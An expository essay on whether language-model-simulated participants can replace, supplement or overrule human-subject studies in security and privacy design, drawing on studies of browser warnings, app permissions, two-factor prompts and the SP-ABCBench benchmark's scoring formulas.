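# Whether simulated participants can replace or overrule human studies in high-stakes security and privacy decisions

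## Human studies, simulated participants and the uses in dispute

Software designers need to know how people will act when security or privacy is at stake, such as whether they will heed a warning, refuse to share their location with an app, or put up with a second step at login. The established way to find out is a human-subject study, which collects answers or behaviour from real people by survey, interview, experiment or field observation. Since about 2022, researchers have also been able to prompt a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer as a particular person or kind of person would. They can repeat this for hundreds of invented people at little cost. Each invented person is a simulated participant. The description the model is given of that person is a persona, which can range from a few demographic facts to a long biography.

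The dispute is about how simulated participants' answers may be used. Using them to rehearse a study is different from basing a decision on them alone, or using them to decide against the evidence from real people.

### Three decisions that human studies shaped

When a web browser cannot confirm that its encrypted connection to a site is private, it stops and shows a warning, and the user either turns back or clicks through. In the early 2010s, users of Google's Chrome turned back at only about a third of these warnings. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) tried to write a better warning. Following earlier research, they removed technical terms, simplified the text to roughly a sixth-grade reading level and named things that an attacker might steal. For a month in 2014, pre-release users of Chrome saw one of four versions. In the old layout, the new text raised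 the rate at which users turned back only from 30.9% to 32.1%. The rate rose to 58.3% when the team also changed the layout, making the safe choice a bright blue button and putting the option to proceed behind a link marked "Advanced". Contrary to the team's expectations, a yellow background did worse than a grey one, at 53.3%, and Google shipped the grey version. The new text also did little to improve understanding. In a separate survey, 49.2% of respondents picked the right threat from two options, up from 37.7% with the old text but no better than chance.

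The second case is Android's default rule for app permissions. The phone asks the user when an app first requests data such as the contact list, and after one yes it typically grants later requests without asking. Mendes, Brandão and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of User Expectation on Mobile App Privacy*, lent 93 volunteers in Portugal phones that kept asking, for at least a week each. Apps on these phones checked for permissions about 837 times per person per day, so nobody could have answered every request and most had to be handled by some rule. The volunteers answered 65,261 requests, almost half of which they had not expected. In 15% of cases, Android 9's default rule would have allowed a request that the volunteer refused. Wijesekera and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, had already found in a 36-person field study that at least 80% of participants would have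 blocked some request. According to Mendes and colleagues, research on whether people can see the app making the request preceded Android 10's separate permission for tracking location in the background. The same question now arises for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports a study of which data people would let such agents use; a quarter of its permission questions included data that the task did not need.

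Two-factor login, the third case, adds a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, to the password. Few people turn it on unprompted. *Driving 2FA Adoption at Scale* (Golla, Ho and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people act when they feel responsible for their own safety or when the company shows that it takes responsibility. The study showed 697,212 Facebook users in the United States nine versions of a prompt, which combined three headlines with three body texts. The headline about what the user could do raised clicks on the "Turn On" button by 33% over a neutral one, while "Your security is our responsibility" had no detectable effect. A sentence explaining how the second step works raised clicks by 28%, but a promise that it would take only a few minutes did not raise them. About one user in a hundred clicked on the neutral prompt, so the 33% gain meant roughly three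 more clicks per thousand users, a difference that an experiment with a few hundred participants would have missed.

Human-subject studies can also mislead. In the laboratory experiments that Felt and colleagues review, participants ignored most browser warnings, and in one experiment 40% said afterwards that the laboratory setting had influenced them. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) observed more than 25 million warnings in ordinary use. Firefox users clicked through only a third of warnings about encrypted connections and a tenth of those about malware and phishing. Anyone who checks a simulation against human results therefore has to specify which study those results come from.

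### Why these choices are hard to predict

In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) gave people 90 minutes to sign and encrypt a message with an email encryption program that had a good interface by the standards of the day. Most failed. One reason is that "security is usually a secondary goal." People sit down to send email or buy something, and they want to be protected while they do it. They also get little feedback, since nothing on the screen can show that an eavesdropper has failed. And a mistake may be impossible to repair by the time anyone notices it, because once a secret has been exposed, even briefly, nobody can be sure that it went unread.

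Sauvik Das makes a related point about reward in the post *Usability is not enough*. A security tool that works well appears to do nothing, because its benefit is preventing something that might otherwise happen, perhaps years from now. Friends and colleagues who might copy someone's use of the tool mostly can't see it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, cite much the same features as reasons to ask whether a model that simulates people well in other areas will also do so in security and privacy.

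Whitten and Tygar observed that if researchers ask participants outright to perform a security task, the study no longer tests whether they would have thought of it themselves. Simulated participants are especially exposed to this problem because the text they are given includes the security choice, and they have no other task, such as reading email, to compete with it. In the field, by contrast, Chrome users decided how to respond to half of all warnings about encrypted connections within 2.1 seconds.

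Four ideas recur in this literature. The privacy paradox is the gap between people's stated privacy concerns and their behavior. Das, Faklaris and colleagues (2022), in *The Security & Privacy Acceptance Framework*, suggest that social norms may explain part of this gap, since early adopters of security tools can seem paranoid to others. Privacy calculus is the theory that people weigh the benefits of disclosure against the risks, and that trust and uncertainty affect their judgment. Bounded rationality, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, holds that people decide with limited attention and knowledge, and so depart from the best choice in systematic ways. Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, judges a flow of information by the norms of the setting it comes from. A map app respects those norms when it reads a person's location to give her directions,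 but may violate them if it reads her location in the background at night.

Because of the privacy paradox, a simulation that matches survey answers might still get behaviour wrong. Contextual integrity raises a different difficulty because it concerns which flows of information are appropriate, and counting what people click is not enough to determine that.

### One simulation, step by step

Li and colleagues re-ran published studies with simulated participants. One of the original studies found that people disclose more about themselves on a website that looks like a casual quiz than on one that looks like a professional survey.

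To build a population, the researchers first draw records from a public sample of the United States census, each listing a person's sex, age, education and income. They choose the records so that the group resembles the people in the original study or, where the original gives no detail, American internet users. They calculate how many records of each kind to draw by multiplying the sample size by the target share for each trait. If half the sample should be women, 30% should hold a bachelor's degree and 20% should be aged 25 to 34, a sample of 200 gets 200 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6 women of that age with that degree. This calculation treats sex, age and education as unrelated, although they are related in a real population.

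The researchers then create a persona. The simplest kind lists only the four facts. For a richer one, a language model turns the facts into a biography of 120 to 150 words, with a name, a job, hobbies and a family. One example is Marcus, a 34-year-old warehouse supervisor who coaches his daughter's soccer team. The researchers may also have the model add the person's general attitude to security and privacy, or traits relevant to the scenario being tested. The model invents everything in the biography beyond the four facts.

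The prompt contains the persona, followed by the task. In a survey, the task is the questionnaire. In an experiment, it is a description or picture of a situation, with a fixed set of actions to choose from. The situation has two versions that differ in one respect, here the look of the website. Each simulated participant answers once. A setting called "temperature" controls how much chance affects the model's choice of words. The researchers set it high when they generate personas, so that the personas vary, and low when they collect answers, so that the answers stay stable.

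Last, they tally the responses. If 70% of the simulated participants disclose on the casual site and 50% on the professional one, the ratio is 1.4, and the researchers can compare its direction and size with the published effect. Questionnaires take a little more work, because the researchers have to score the answers by the original instrument's rules before they compare averages and spread.

Simulating a group of participants produces a claim about the group. That claim is judged by population-level accuracy, meaning how closely totals, averages and relationships match those of real people. *Text-Based Personas for Simulating User Privacy Decisions* (2026) separates this kind of work from simulations of particular individuals, where a model receives someone's interview or past answers and has to predict that person's next one. Those simulations are judged by individual-level accuracy, which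 a method can lack even if it is accurate for the population.

### From opinion polls to crash dummies

The method comes from political science. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, an early large language model, short first-person backstories built from demographic facts and had it answer as those people. They called this "silicon sampling" and used "algorithmic fidelity" to mean the model's capacity to reproduce the attitudes of many different groups. In one study, they gave the model all but one of a respondent's answers from the 2016 American National Election Studies and had it predict the missing one. Its predictions agreed fairly well with the real answers. By September 2025 other papers had cited the work more than 1,300 times, according to *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), which repeats the procedure to see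 whether different set-ups change the result.

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) simulated experiments rather than surveys. They proposed "Turing Experiments", in which a model re-runs a known human-subject study by simulating a full set of participants. In their view, Alan Turing's imitation game, which tests whether a machine can pass for one human, is a poor test because it shows little about which people and behaviours a model can imitate. They also remarked that if simulating people were easy, nobody would need to run experiments on them.

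Other fields took up the idea with varying caution. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) notes that marketing researchers have proposed silicon samples mainly for early stages such as pretests and pilot studies. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) sets strict requirements for "virtual subjects", including answers that nobody could tell from human ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that samples from a newer model, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, still "diverge meaningfully" from human ones.

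In August 2025, Asadi, Appiah and colleagues proposed using personas as "crash dummies" in *Toward Building Behavioral Testbeds for Security and Privacy*, an image they took from a 2007 paper by John Bowles. They collected 128 personas from 35 articles, including ordinary users, attackers and security staff, and planned to have three language models play them through scenarios such as receiving a phishing email. At each decision point, the persona picks an action, and the system reports any weaknesses this reveals. They also planned a comparison with three human security analysts on the same scenarios.

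Asadi and colleagues were reporting work in progress, with results from three personas, and offered their findings as "insights for expert review rather than definitive predictions". The comparison with crash-test dummies suggests stronger evidence than that. Li and colleagues quote the slogan and ask, "But can they?" Engineers can learn from a crash-test dummy because someone first compared its chest and neck with human ones. The personas had not yet been compared with people.

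### Replacing, supplementing, overruling

Suppose the Chrome team had had simulated users in 2014. It could have used them to replace a human study, by showing the four warnings to 5,000 of them and shipping the winner with no human-subject study of the question. It could have used them to supplement the field experiment, by finding confusing phrases or narrowing a long list of drafts before running it. Or it could have used them to overrule the field experiment, by shipping yellow because more of the simulated users turned back at yellow, even though grey had beaten yellow by five points in the experiment.

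Any of these uses is decision-critical if a different simulated result would have changed the decision. Replacing a human study is nearly always decision-critical, while supplementing one may or may not be.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, also distinguish between exploratory and confirmatory research. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis derived from a theory, while exploratory research searches among many possible hypotheses for ones worth testing. In what they call "simulate-then-validate", researchers use simulated answers to choose what to test and then test it on people. In "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that a model matched people in one setting and then trust it in a neighbouring one where no human data exist. Replacing human participants usually relies on this second approach. Hullman and colleagues find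 that it is useful for much exploratory work but lacks the statistical guarantees that confirmatory research requires, because agreement in one setting cannot rule out systematic error in the next.

Predictive and normative uses also differ because click rates, whether from human or simulated participants, cannot settle normative questions. How many people will click "Turn On" is a prediction, but whether a company should block the whole screen until they respond is a normative judgement about what is acceptable. Golla and colleagues found that blocking prompts raised clicks by over 20%, although earlier research had found that users do not like them. The responsibility headline worked best, but the researchers added that they do not hold users solely, or even primarily, responsible for their own security.

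These distinctions clarify what Li and colleagues warn against in the ethics statement of their February 2026 paper. They see a risk that people will use simulations to "replace or overrule" studies of real people in high-stakes security or privacy decisions, and they caution against using simulations for "decision-critical or normative judgments". They consider simulations good enough for brainstorming what might worry users or go wrong, with experts judging the output, but too unreliable for estimating adoption rates or effect sizes.

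They base the warning on accuracy, since the twelve models they tested averaged between 50 and 64 points out of 100 for agreement with published findings. These scores support the caution about decision-critical use, though better models could weaken it. The scores give much less support to the caution about normative judgements. Even a model that predicted everyone's clicks perfectly would not settle who ought to decide about blocking prompts, so that caution needs a separate argument.

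### Hard cases

A simulation supplements a human study only if the human study is carried out. For example, a team might simulate reactions to a new login prompt as a pilot for a human test. If the launch date then moves up and somebody cancels the test before the prompt is released, the simulation has replaced the test, even if nobody intended this and the project plan still lists the simulation as a pilot. Monitoring real users after launch, as Google did with its warning, helps with the next version but comes too late for the first, and the harm from an exposed secret cannot be undone.

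Published work can also leave it unclear whether simulated users replaced human participants. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) applies simulated users to real product decisions, and all the user responses it reports are synthetic. Whether they replaced human studies in a given case depends on what else the partner organisation did before it shipped the product.

Screening is harder to classify. Hullman and colleagues describe choosing the most promising of many designs for a human test as an exploratory use, but participants then evaluate only the designs that were chosen. Suppose that the Facebook researchers had first tested their nine prompts on simulated users and kept the three with the company-responsibility headline, a choice that a respectable theory supported. The experiment that followed could have been large and well run, but it would have missed the headline that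 increased clicks by a third. The simulation would have supplemented the human study for the three prompts it kept, but replaced it for the other six, which made its use decision-critical. Rejecting a good design this way goes unnoticed, unlike accepting a bad one that then fails with real users. A team can detect such mistakes by adding a few randomly chosen rejected designs to the human test.

Researchers have suggested using simulation to reach small or hard-to-recruit groups. A team with a good study of the general public might add simulated users with intellectual disabilities and call the simulation a supplement, but it would still have asked no one from that group. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) illustrates what the team could miss. Adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities saw a browser warning much like Chrome's, and none of them continued to the unsafe site.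 One participant looked first at "Advanced" because that button was on the left. Another chose "Back to safety" after her mother read both button names aloud. A persona based on age, sex, education and income would not include that kind of help.

Overruling can be hard to spot because the team has often found a fault in the human study first. In the Portuguese permission study, for example, 71% of volunteers were between 18 and 24, and more than half worked or studied in computing. A company whose simulation favoured a looser default could fairly object that this sample does not represent its customers. If the company would have accepted the study had the two results agreed, the simulation has overruled it. If it would have rejected the study anyway, it has no usable human evidence on the question, and following the simulation is a replacement.

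## The argument for using simulated participants

The argument for simulated participants has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human-subject studies are slow and expensive, and some of them harm the people who take part.
2. Teams therefore make many security and privacy decisions with no study at all.
3. Simulated answers carry some information about how real people would respond.
4. So a team that consults simulated participants will decide better than one that does not.

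Most researchers accept the costs but disagree about how much information simulated answers carry. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that teams will give those answers roughly the weight they deserve.

### What human studies cost

Analysts in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, are among the hardest people to survey because they have heavy workloads, many burn out, and confidentiality rules limit what they may say. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, note that researchers have delayed or abandoned surveys because too few experts responded. For their own survey on how such centres use AI, they recruited six people through professional contacts. Six answers cannot show how opinion divides across a profession, so a model that can simulate hundreds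 of respondents is appealing.

Ordinary users are easier to find, but they tire. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) call controlled user studies the gold standard for learning what people want done with their data, but list three drawbacks: expense, delay and privacy fatigue, in which people who feel overwhelmed make poor privacy choices. Their example is the designer of a healthcare assistant who needs to know when it may pass a user's mental-health information to relatives, clinicians or government agencies. Five kinds of information, six recipients and four purposes make 120 questions, which is more than most people will answer with care, but a model can answer them all without tiring. Flemings and Annavaram would use simulation for quick checks early in the design and human studies closer to release, although the best model they tested matched people's answers only 40.4% of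 the time.

Some products have too many possible designs to test them all with users. The Facebook experiment on two-factor login showed each of its nine prompts to an average of about 77,000 people. A team with five headlines, four explanations and three layouts has sixty possible prompts. Testing them all at that rate would take more than 4.6 million users. Most teams don't have nearly that many, so they have to discard most of the prompts on some other basis.

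*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, the November 2026 work on product decisions, adds two more drawbacks of testing with real people. A live test exposes existing customers to designs that may be bad, and a bad security warning leaves some of them less protected while the test runs. Traits in a real population are also often correlated. Older users may also have older phones and lower incomes, which makes it hard to tell which of these matters. Personas can be made to differ in a single trait. For a study of an in-car assistant, the researchers gave each of 50 personas a twin that differed only in whether it volunteered its travel preferences or waited for the assistant to ask.

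It is harder to document that many decisions go ahead without a study, because there are no papers about studies nobody ran. The abandoned surveys are one sign. *UXAgent* (2025), which presents a tool for simulated usability tests, describes company researchers who may get only one chance to run a study and have little room to improve its design beforehand. The number of choices also makes the premise plausible, since no company can run a study for every default behind a phone's permission checks.

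### Three tools and how their developers checked them

UXAgent gives each persona control of a web browser. One part of the program reacts quickly to the page while another reflects more slowly on what the persona wants, and both write to a shared memory. In the evaluation, 60 simulated shoppers had the goal of buying a jacket on a mock shopping site. Forty-five bought something, spending $57.50 on average. Five user-experience researchers then reviewed the recordings and questioned the simulated shoppers in a chat window. They rated the chat 4.8 and the realism of the data 3.0. The developers acknowledge that they did not compare the simulated shoppers quantitatively with human ones.

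Several of the five participants noticed that non-binary personas bought less often, and one guessed that the shop stocked too few unisex styles. In one persona's log, she found a search for a unisex jacket, a click on a women's jacket and no purchase. The developers treat this as proof that she was right. But the model had generated the behaviour in the log, and another participant suspected that this behaviour reflected stereotypes about how men and women shop. The log alone is not enough to tell whether the shop lacked unisex styles or the model reproduced a stereotype.

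The simulated shoppers also read a simplified text version of each page, without images or visual layout. Layout mattered more than wording in the Chrome experiment. An agent like this might have noticed the extra click behind "Advanced", but not the bright blue button.

One of the twelve partner studies in *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* centered on privacy. A thousand simulated professionals explored a networking service's website; 97.6% reached the sign-up page, but 0.9% said they would register. Their explanations mentioned unclear identity checks and what the company would do with their documents, so the researchers suggested revising what the site tells people before they register. The advice is sensible, but the 0.9% came from a single model, not from real people's decisions.

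For some studies, the researchers compared several models or removed the personas to see what changed. One study tested a marketplace where customers pay a stranger to inspect a flat or a used car. Two versions of GPT-5.6 played the same 1,000 customers, and with both, distrust of the inspector came far ahead of price as the main obstacle. But the service was relevant to nearly every customer in one version's responses and to between 31% and 75% in the other's, depending on the task. The two versions chose the same price only 27% of the time.

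Even close agreement between models would be weak evidence, because they are trained on much the same text and may make the same mistakes about customers. Agreement can also reflect what the researchers wrote into the personas. In a study of screening for clinical trials, between 97.5% and 100% of simulated pharmacists, depending on the model, put medication compatibility first, but their personas had already specified their professional responsibilities and what to look for in a review. The researchers claim only "directional evidence" for later tests with people, but they also write that this evidence "steers design and strategic decisions", so its use is decision-critical.

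*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of these difficulties by analysing the personas' reasoning instead of their answers. Fifty personas take a draft questionnaire, and a second model reads the reasoning before each answer to find questions that personas interpret differently. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-made content in the past month. A persona unfamiliar with AI answered "Not sure" because it might not recognise such content, while a knowledgeable one answered "Often" because it would. The question therefore measured skill at spotting AI content as well as exposure to it. Any researcher can confirm this by rereading the question, even if the personas don't resemble real people.

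Hazra and colleagues compared their tool with a $200 pilot on six people and with a model that simply read the questionnaire. Theirs is the only one of the three tools that has been compared directly with human participants, though four of the team rated the resulting criticisms themselves. On a scale from 0 to 3, the tool's criticisms averaged 2.44, the plain model's 2.31 and the human participants' 1.53. Only two of the six participants offered any criticism. The tool found 49 errors of at least moderate importance that the plain model missed, and missed 11 that the plain model found. Some of this gain may come from a newer model, because the tool ran partly on Claude Opus 4.8 while the plain model was the older Opus 4.6. When twelve outside researchers tried the tool on their own studies, they lowered its estimate of a problem's severity about four times as often as they raised it.

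### Better than no study?

A team without a study still has its designers' experience, published research on similar products and figures from its own earlier releases. People usually defend an unchecked simulation as better than no study, but the simulation has to improve on these sources.

Suppose a team must choose between two warnings, A and B. Its own judgement favours A and is right with probability *p*, which is above one half. A simulation picks the better warning, whichever that is, with probability *q*. If the simulation picks A, the team ships A, as it would have done anyway. If the simulation picks B, the probability that A is still the better warning is

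*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

This falls below one half only when *q* is greater than *p*. So if the two possible wrong choices are equally harmful, a simulation less reliable than the team's judgement should never change the decision. Following a more reliable simulation raises the chance of a right choice from *p* to *q*.

However, the team has to know *q*. Suppose a team's judgement is right 70% of the time and a simulation is right 60% of the time. If the team believes the simulation is 90% reliable and follows it, the team's success rate drops to 60%. Without human answers for comparison, the team has little way to discover its mistake.

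A weak signal is most useful when the team has no view of its own and mistakes would do little harm. When a team is choosing which of sixty draft prompts to develop further, a simulation that is right 55% of the time is better than tossing a coin. High-stakes decisions need stronger evidence. If wrongly shipping B would do nine times as much harm as wrongly shipping A, the team should ship B only when it is more than 90% sure that B is better. A team that starts from even odds would need a simulation that is right more than 90% of the time to be that sure.

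Large simulated samples make it easy to overrate *q*. In another of the partner studies, 400 personas considered revised terms for hiring an accountant. The revision raised acceptance by 28.5 percentage points with GPT-5.6 (95% interval 24.1 to 32.9) and by 9.3 points with Claude Opus 5 (95% interval 6.4 to 12.1). The intervals do not overlap, so at least one must miss the figure for real clients. The researchers warn that such intervals describe variation within the simulation and leave out how far it is from real people. Adding personas would narrow both intervals without bringing either closer to the figure for real clients. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found simulated users to be unreliable proxies in tests of customer-service agents, and warned that developers who rely on them could release systems that serve some groups badly.

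Cheap simulation may also replace studies that would otherwise have taken place. UXAgent's developers worry that researchers will be tempted to bypass real users, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) raises the same concern about sensitive subjects. One participant in the UXAgent evaluation said that finding even five or ten people for a pilot is very hard, so she could run her pilot on the model. How often teams drop a study this way seems to be unknown.

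The damage would depend on which studies teams dropped. Suppose that, of 100 decisions, 80 would have had no human study and 20 would have had one. If simulation raises the share of right choices among the 80 from 60% to 65%, teams make four more right choices. If a human study leads to the right choice 90% of the time and simulation 65%, each study replaced by a simulation loses a quarter of a right choice on average, so teams would have to replace 16 of the 20 to cancel the gain. But teams have most reason to run studies where a mistake would do serious harm. If mistakes in those 20 decisions did five times as much harm as mistakes in the other 80, replacing four studies would be enough to produce a net loss.

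### People at special risk

Victims of abuse, stalking or surveillance are the hardest people to study safely. An interview may make a survivor relive what happened, and an abuser who monitors her phone may find out that she took part. Using simulated participants avoids both risks. In *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, Lin (2024) criticizes replacing human participants but still sees a use for simulation in studying hard-to-reach people and ethically difficult situations such as war and suicide.

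Existing simulations of people at risk mostly serve other purposes. *SimAI* (2026) simulates psychologically vulnerable users in long conversations to test whether a chatbot reinforces delusions or mishandles talk of suicide. Researchers cannot easily put real patients through such tests repeatedly, so some have had psychologists play the patients. The simulated conversations exposed failures similar to those the psychologists had found. A simulated user need not be typical to reveal such a failure, as long as a real person might behave that way. SimAI's developers leave open whether their findings carry over to real conversations. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (2025) mentions simulations that build resilience to sexual grooming or empathy with targets of cyberbullying, but these are teaching aids and are not offered as evidence of what victims think.

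No published study appears to have simulated victims of abuse, stalking or surveillance and compared the results with real victims' answers. The nearest evidence comes from *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), which evaluated how models answer questions from people whose abusers use technology against them. Many answers left out essential safety warnings. Models often recommended parental-control software as if it were always legitimate, although an abuser can use it to spy on a partner. Participants in an accompanying user study feared that following some of the advice could make the abuse worse. A model might simulate survivors better than it advises them, but one that overlooks the danger of a monitoring app seems unlikely to simulate accurately someone who lives with that danger.

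A phone maker might need to decide whether to alert both people when one of them stops sharing her location. If she is leaving a violent partner, the alert could reveal that to the partner. If simulated survivors of abuse wrongly approve of the alert, the company has no human answers to check theirs against, and getting some would require the interviews it hoped to avoid.

Checking the model on a similar group may not help. One researcher who tried UnexpectedParrots was studying women and household workers in India. The simulated reasoning described real practices, but from a different labour arrangement than the one under study, and only someone who knew the field could notice.

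A safer way to help such vulnerable people is to use the same tool to fix a badly written questionnaire before they answer it. A researcher studying women's access to digital finance in Ethiopia had drafted questions about whether a wife could use her husband's phone. From the tool's output, she saw that many of the women were widowed or had never married, and that a brother, son or nephew might control the phone. This also matters for privacy, because whoever lends a phone may be able to see what the borrower did on it. Some of the simulated assumptions were wrong for her field site, but she knew the place and could discard them.

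### Where Anthis and Lin disagree

The fullest defence of simulation comes from Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. They point out that human samples are expensive and hard to make representative, and they cite encouraging results, including one in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in effects across 70 experiments, after adjustment for measurement error. They also concede five problems:

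- **Diversity:** simulated answers vary too little. In a game where players name a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for naming exactly one less than their opponent, models almost always chose 19 or 20. People's choices varied much more, with a median of 17.
- **Bias:** models misrepresent particular groups in systematic ways.
- **Sycophancy:** models tend to give answers that please the user.
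- **Alienness:** models can match human results by unhuman means, so that broad patterns look right while answers to single questions do not.
- **Generalisation:** accuracy on familiar questions and populations may not extend to new ones.

Anthis and colleagues think researchers can solve all five. They suggest replacing bare demographic labels with long interviews, training models on data from experiments, and asking a model to predict people's answers as an expert would, instead of playing a participant. For now they recommend simulation for pilots and exploratory work, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding a false one. In a July article from Stanford (2025), Anthis went further and spoke of a chance to add models to "any part" of the research pipeline and of substantial improvement within a year. More than a year later, the two versions of GPT-5.6 in the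 marketplace study still differed on who the customers were.

Lin identifies six fallacies behind the idea of replacing human participants. Three concern the nature of the models: mistaking skill at predicting text for human intelligence, treating a match with human answers as proof that the same mental process produced them, and talking about a model as if it had beliefs and feelings. A company that only wants to know how many people will click can largely ignore these three if the predictions are accurate.

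The remaining three fallacies bear directly on decisions. One is to assume that a model answers like the average human. Developers build models to be helpful and to outperform people, using text that overrepresents young, Western and well-off writers. GPT-4 does better than people on puzzles that hasty thinkers get wrong. Phishing emails exploit haste, so a more capable model may be a worse substitute for a hurried employee. Another fallacy is to treat an identity label such as "Black woman" as determining how someone thinks. Lin prefers fuller descriptions, but warns that these too may reflect the researcher's assumptions about which parts of an identity matter.

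Lin calls the last one the substitution fallacy, which means using models as the main source of evidence about human minds. Researchers cannot assume in advance that simulated answers match those of the group in question. They have to check them against human answers, so the simulation does not replace the human study.

That dilemma is weaker than it seems. An engineer checks a thermometer against a standard and then trusts it for new readings. Similarly, if a simulation that matched human answers on fifty privacy questions were reliable on the fifty-first, researchers could answer that question without another human study. Lin replies that past agreement doesn't guarantee future agreement, because attitudes change while a model's training text stays fixed. Anthis and colleagues also think simulations must generalise reliably before they can be widely used, but they expect further research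 to achieve this.

Both sides therefore accept that human studies are costly and that simulated answers carry some information, and both would use simulation to prepare human studies today. They disagree about whether simulation could ever improve a decision when nobody has put the same question to people. Researchers have not settled how to test this. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* argues that methods for validating simulations of many interacting agents remain sparse and inconsistent, and warns against using unvalidated simulations where the stakes are high. Testing is even harder in security and privacy, where some of the decisions that most need evidence concern situations few people have encountered, such as an AI agent asking to read their email. For these decisions, there are few past human answers to check a model against.

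## How well simulations reproduce known findings about groups of users

The averages of 50 to 64 behind Li and colleagues' warning come from SP-ABCBench, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It appears to be the broadest benchmark of simulated participants in security and privacy. Each test scores from 0 to 100 how well simulated participants match the people in part of a human study. The averages depend on three scoring formulas, one of which gives the highest scores to simulations that exaggerate what people do.

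### Thirty tests from fifteen studies

The benchmark has 30 tests drawn from 15 human studies. The A, B and C in its name stand for attitude, behaviour and coherence.

In four tests of attitudes, the simulated participants fill in an established questionnaire on privacy or security, and the researchers compare their scores with the published ones. One questionnaire has six items, such as whether the respondent is extremely motivated to take every step needed to keep accounts safe.

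Eleven tests cover behaviour by comparing situations that differ in one respect, like the casual and professional websites. In one, a service offers to text people coupons when they are near a shop, and half the participants also read that a privacy law protects them. In another, participants who have supposedly shoplifted must decide whether to admit it in a questionnaire, after reading that either 25% or 75% of earlier respondents admitted it.

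The remaining fifteen tests cover coherence, meaning that answers relate to each other as they do in people. People who worry more about privacy tend to see more risk in disclosing information and to be less willing to disclose it, so simulated participants should show the same pattern. Other tests check whether security attitudes are linked to traits such as impulsiveness as strongly as in human samples, or differ as much between people under and over 40.

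Li and colleagues ran every test with four kinds of persona: demographic facts alone, an invented biography, a biography that includes general attitudes to security and privacy, and a biography tailored to the test. The twelve models all date from 2025 and came from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. They include GPT-5 twice because the researchers tested it with minimal reasoning and again with more.

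### How the scores are calculated

Attitude scores use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread:

score = 100 × (1 − |*d*| / 2), with a minimum of 0

If simulated participants average 5.8 on a scale where people average 5.5, and the standard deviation is 1.2, *d* is 0.25 and the score is 87.5. A score of 60 means a gap of 0.8 standard deviations, which social scientists usually call large. If answers followed a bell curve, a simulation that was 0.8 standard deviations too high would make the average participant more concerned about privacy than 79% of real people. The formula also takes little account of how much answers vary, so a simulation in which everyone gave exactly the human average would score 100.

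Coherence scores work similarly. For correlations, the score falls from 100 to 0 as the gap between the simulated and human figures grows from 0 to 0.5. If the human correlation is 0.45 and the simulated one is 0.30, the score is 70. A simulated correlation of 0 would score only 10 on that test, but 80 on one where the human correlation was 0.10. For differences between groups, such as men and women, the formula compares *t*-statistics, which divide the difference by its standard error, and the score reaches 0 when the simulated and human *t*-statistics are 2 apart.

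Behaviour scores are calculated from the ratio between conditions, *r*, such as the disclosure rate on the casual website divided by the rate on the professional one. A value above 1 is meant to show that the effect is in the same direction as in people.

- If *r* is 1 or less, score = 50 × *r*.
- If *r* is above 1, score = 50 + 50 × ln(*r*) / ln(100), with *r* capped at 100.

The logarithms mean that each tenfold increase in the ratio adds 25 points. The same score therefore has very different meanings in the three groups of tests:

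| Score | Attitude: gap between averages, in standard deviations | Behaviour: ratio between conditions | Coherence: gap between correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 1 (no effect) | 0.25 |
| 60 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.20 |
| 90 | 0.2 | 40 | 0.05 |
| 95 | 0.1 | 63 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 or more | 0 |

The attitude and coherence formulas include the human result, but the behaviour formula does not, so a simulation scores higher on behaviour when it produces a larger effect, even if the effect in people is small.

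### What a high behaviour score shows

Human effects in these experiments are much smaller than the ratios needed for high scores. In *What Is Privacy Worth?* (2013), women shopping at a mall near Pittsburgh received a gift card for completing a survey. Some received an anonymous $10 card, whose purchases nobody could link to their names, and could swap it for a $12 card that recorded their names. Others received the $12 card and could swap it for the anonymous one. In the first group, 52.1% kept the anonymous card, while only 9.7% of the second group gave up $2 to get it. The first percentage is 5.4 times the second, so a simulation that reproduced both exactly would score 68.

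The website experiment had a smaller effect. Two hundred students answered questions about embarrassing or illegal behaviour on one of three web pages. One page had their university's crest and a formal title. Another was called "How BAD Are U???" and had a cartoon devil logo. On average, students admitted to 17% of the behaviours on the formal page and 28% on the devil page, a ratio of about 1.65. Yet other students rated the devil page as much less secure. A simulation that matched this result exactly would score 55, only five points more than one in which the page made no difference.

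In Li and colleagues' example of a high-scoring simulation of this experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.14 using demographic personas. By the printed formula, that score requires a ratio of about 11, more than six times the human ratio. The simulation got the direction of the effect right but greatly overstated its size.

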